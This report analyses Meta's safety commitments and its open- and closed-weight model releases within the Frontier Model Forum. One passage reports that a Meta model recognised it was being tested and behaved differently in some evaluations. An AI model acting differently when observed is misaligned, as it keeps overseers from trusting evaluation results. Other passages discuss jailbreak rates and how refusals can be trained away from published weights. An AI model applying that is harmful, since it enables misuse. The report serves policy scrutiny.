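The estimate of marginal risk can also be wrong. Developers make it before a release, but users may later discover new abilities or combine the model with better tools, and the developer cannot take back published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses this irreversibility and found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment. A model adds less risk as its rivals catch up, but it may cause harm before they do.

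In its June 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged another problem, which it called "risk creep". A developer compares its model with the latest ones, finds only a small increase in risk and releases it. The next developer then includes that model in its own baseline. For example, if ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total increase would be 63%. One irresponsible release could also shift the baseline for everyone. If the models are open-weight, nobody can bring the baseline back down by withdrawing them.

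A fixed baseline avoids risk creep. For example, when Anthropic first assessed its models' risks, before adding safeguards, it compared the models with what was possible in 2023. The Forum objected that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones went ahead, but it left the question open.

Meta has since moved partway towards a fixed baseline. Its 2025 framework covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources. The Forum understood those tools and resources to include other companies' frontier models. In 2026 Meta changed the comparison to existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". It also now judges its cyberattack scenarios against what would be possible without frontier AI. A rival's open-weight model therefore no longer removes an outcome from the framework's scope. But under Meta's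 definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people, the comparison group may still use "existing AI models". If it does, a new model will look safer whenever a rival has already released a similar one.

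## What Meta has done as a member since 2024

Meta has been a member of the Forum since May 2024. In that time it stopped publishing the weights of its best models, keeping its next flagship on its own servers, and then published the weights of a later version. Its work in the Forum is hard for outsiders to see, but its releases are better documented, especially since April 2026, when it began publishing long safety reports.

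### Work inside the Forum

Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, which Polina Zvyagina held at the time of the 2024–25 annual report. Meta also signed the March 2025 information-sharing agreement. On 4 June 2026, Meserole told Congress that all six Forum members, including Meta, were party to the agreement.

The Forum publishes its work collectively, so Meta's share is difficult to isolate. According to the Forum's *Annual Report*, experts from inside and outside the member companies met regularly to discuss biological risks, and their meetings informed three briefs. One brief proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep within the company. The Forum presented this as its members' preliminary thinking and did not say which company had proposed what.

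Outsiders also cannot trace any contribution to the information-sharing back to Meta. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged safety protocols as well as jailbreaks, but it named no company. Members had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Because the exchange is confidential by design, the lack of a visible contribution is not evidence that Meta held back.

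Some other members have been more visible than Meta. News reports in April 2026 said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to stop rivals from copying their models. In his testimony, Meserole cited material about such copying that all three had published in February, but nothing similar from Meta. Meta had less to protect at the time, since anyone could download the best model it had released.

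Meta has benefited from the AI Safety Fund's grants, though it is not a listed supporter. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, and Meta now uses the test on its Muse models. This is the clearest public link between the Forum's work and Meta's testing, but Meta did not need to be a member to use the test, because it is also available to other safety teams, regulators and academics.

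### The last Llama models

The table lists Meta's main releases since it joined, with what it published about severe risks.

| Model | Released | Form of release | Meta's finding on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open weights | No significant uplift in chemical, biological or cyber studies |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open weights | No plausible catastrophic cyber risk; no chemical or biological results in the model card |
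| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Hosted, in Meta's own products | Chemical and biological risk high before safeguards; all risks moderate or lower after |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Hosted, with an API | Chemical and biological risk high, and cyber risk possibly high, before safeguards; all moderate or lower after |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights | All risks moderate or lower, two of them by inference |
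| Muse Spark Open (Muse Spark 1.2) | October 2026 | Open weights | Met the framework's thresholds for release |

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its most capable model, two months after joining the Forum. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes two uplift studies. In one, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. In the other, 62 volunteers from Meta attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model's help. Neither study found significant uplift. Studies of this size can detect a large effect but may easily miss a small one.

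Llama 4 was Meta's first major release after it published its Frontier AI Framework. In the model card, Meta concluded that the two models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. For chemical and biological weapons, it described the kinds of tests it had run but gave no results. It therefore published less evidence than it had the year before, when it had no framework.

Llama 4 was also a commercial embarrassment. Meta later admitted that it had raised the model's benchmark scores by using specialised versions it never released, and the public version did worse (Fortune, 2026). According to *Life After Llama* (2026), Meta spent $14.3 billion in June 2025 on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale AI's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. It also began recruiting researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The reorganised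 laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, withheld the weights of its first model.

### Muse Spark and the "high risk" ratings

Meta launched that model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and made it available only through its app and website. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta posted the same day, said the company's revised framework applied to open, API and closed releases.

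Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, was far more detailed than the Llama 4 model card. Meta judged that Muse Spark probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, while cyberattacks and loss of control were at "moderate or lower". It then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for people who might pose a threat. With these safeguards, Meta rated every risk as moderate or lower.

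Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous requests on BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That is well above the 80% that Meta's framework gives as an example of an acceptable result. But Meta ran its refusal tests on the deployed system, which can include safeguards outside the model, so the score does not measure how often the model would refuse if someone downloaded the weights and ran them without such safeguards.

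Meta also tested Muse Spark and three open-source models, which it did not name, on the bottlenecks that normally stop would-be attackers. The strongest open-source model scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3 to 50.0) and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0), but lower on chemical threats (53.3 to 66.7). On these figures, publishing Muse Spark would have added little to the biological risk. Meta still rated it high risk, which is consistent with the 2026 framework, because that framework compares risk with a world without general-purpose AI.

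Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark more often showed awareness of being tested than any model it had previously examined. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and also offered it to outside developers through an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still gave the model a high chemical and biological rating before safeguards, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. The success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. The model was still far behind its rivals on harder tests, solving 0.5% of CyScenarioBench compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was also much harder to jailbreak, with attacks on one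 benchmark succeeding 0.5% of the time, down from 25.2% for the original Muse Spark.

Meta again reduced the ratings to moderate or lower, with safeguards it described as tailored to the API. Most of them would stop working if Meta published the weights, because users could train away the refusals and Meta could no longer monitor their activity. To estimate the model's full abilities, Meta tested a "helpful-only" version without refusal training. Anyone who removed the refusals from published weights would have a model close to that version. The lower rating therefore applies to the API and Meta's own products, and Meta would need a separate assessment before offering the model for download.

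### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in more than a year, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported. Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Meta trained it on data generated by Muse Spark and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Meta lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses. Llama 2's licence had restricted this use.

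In the model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), Meta said its framework did not cover Glimmer because the model was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated every risk as moderate or lower. Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests. Meta inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Glimmer being weaker than the original Muse Spark. That inference is reasonable for cyberattacks, where a less capable model is less dangerous, but less convincing for loss of control, which also depends on how a model tends to behave.

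Glimmer scored 37% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 48% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta applied the marginal-risk argument to Glimmer, a small model well behind the frontier, concluding that it was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open models were already more capable. The card includes no results from retraining Glimmer on dangerous subjects, a test the framework requires before Meta publishes the weights of a frontier model.

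On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which PyTorch confirmed in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model could run on two high-end Mac desktop computers. Its licence lets many developers use it for free but restricts commercial use.

Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights. It said the model met the release thresholds in its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta won't be able to withdraw the weights if readers of that report find a problem.

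The announcement does not give the model's risk rating before safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 had a high rating for chemical and biological risk, and its successor is unlikely to be much less capable. If so, Meta needed either refusals that could withstand retraining or a judgement that the model would add little to what people could already obtain. The second is easier to defend, because Meta's published scores show Kimi K3 doing better than the original Muse Spark on three of the six chemistry and biology tests used for both models. But Meta's April framework had moved away from using rivals' models as the baseline, and the announcement does not specify which baseline Meta used in October.

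Meta has not published the weights of all its models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it launched the Muse Wonder family, which it said could compete at the frontier. It evidently did not publish Wonder's weights at launch, since three days later it called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model.

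### Meta's changing case for openness

In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1. He wrote that open-source AI would spread the technology's benefits most widely and be safer than the alternatives. He also noted that releasing Meta's models would not undercut its revenue because, unlike closed developers, Meta did not depend on selling access to them.

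A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The change was partly one of emphasis, since he had told senators in 2023 that Meta might reconsider openness as systems approached superintelligence. But by the time of the essay, Meta had just begun spending heavily to build such systems.

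In August 2026, on the day Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg made a more political argument in *The Future is for Everyone*. He called the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI was so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he also asked the US government to ease restrictions on training data, which he said gave foreign developers of open models an advantage. He promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models. That would be a real check on management, though it would not give the directors approval over each release.

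Meta may have withheld Muse Spark, which it had rated as probably high risk before safeguards, for safety reasons. But that does not explain why it published a later version six months afterwards, even though the version in between was more capable at cyberattacks. Meta may have improved its safeguards, or lowered its estimate of marginal risk as rival open models caught up.

Competition more easily explains both Meta's turn to closed models and its return to open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* (2026) interpreted the closed phase as an attempt to chase Anthropic and OpenAI. It attributed the return to open weights to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that wanted control over their models. Chinese developers were already serving that demand. Geo News also reported that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight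 model to defend itself against a cyberattack, because closed models restricted security work. For Meta, such an example supports both the commercial and safety cases for openness.

In 2024, Meta argued that openness would not undercut its revenue. That argument is weaker now that Meta offers models through an API, as closed developers do, because once it publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the same model and compete with it. The commercial restrictions on Muse Spark Open may protect some of Meta's API revenue, and withholding the newest models protects more.

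There is no public evidence that the Forum influenced either change. It had published no new rule on open weights that would explain them, and Zuckerberg's stated reasons concerned superintelligence, the distribution of power and competition with China.

### The European code and the White House accord

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor as head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The other five members of the Forum signed it. The code's safety and security chapter commits developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, much as Meta had already promised to do at Seoul. Kaplan objected to the code as a whole, so the refusal does not show that Meta rejected that chapter in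 particular. Members could nevertheless take opposite positions on a major safety commitment and stay in the Forum.

Meta was still bound by the Act after refusing the code. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but as Constantin pointed out, the exemption does not cover frontier models, so Meta could not have avoided those duties for its most capable models by publishing their weights.

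Meta was more willing to accept outside checks in the United States. Reuters reported that on 3 December 2026 the White House said Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline implements a voluntary accord signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The agreement did not come through the Forum. The White House's list includes Nvidia and SpaceX, which were not among the six Forum members Meserole listed in June, and omits Amazon and Microsoft, which were.

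How much the audits affect Meta depends largely on whether the auditors examine its open-weight releases. In August the administration had told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its own voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.
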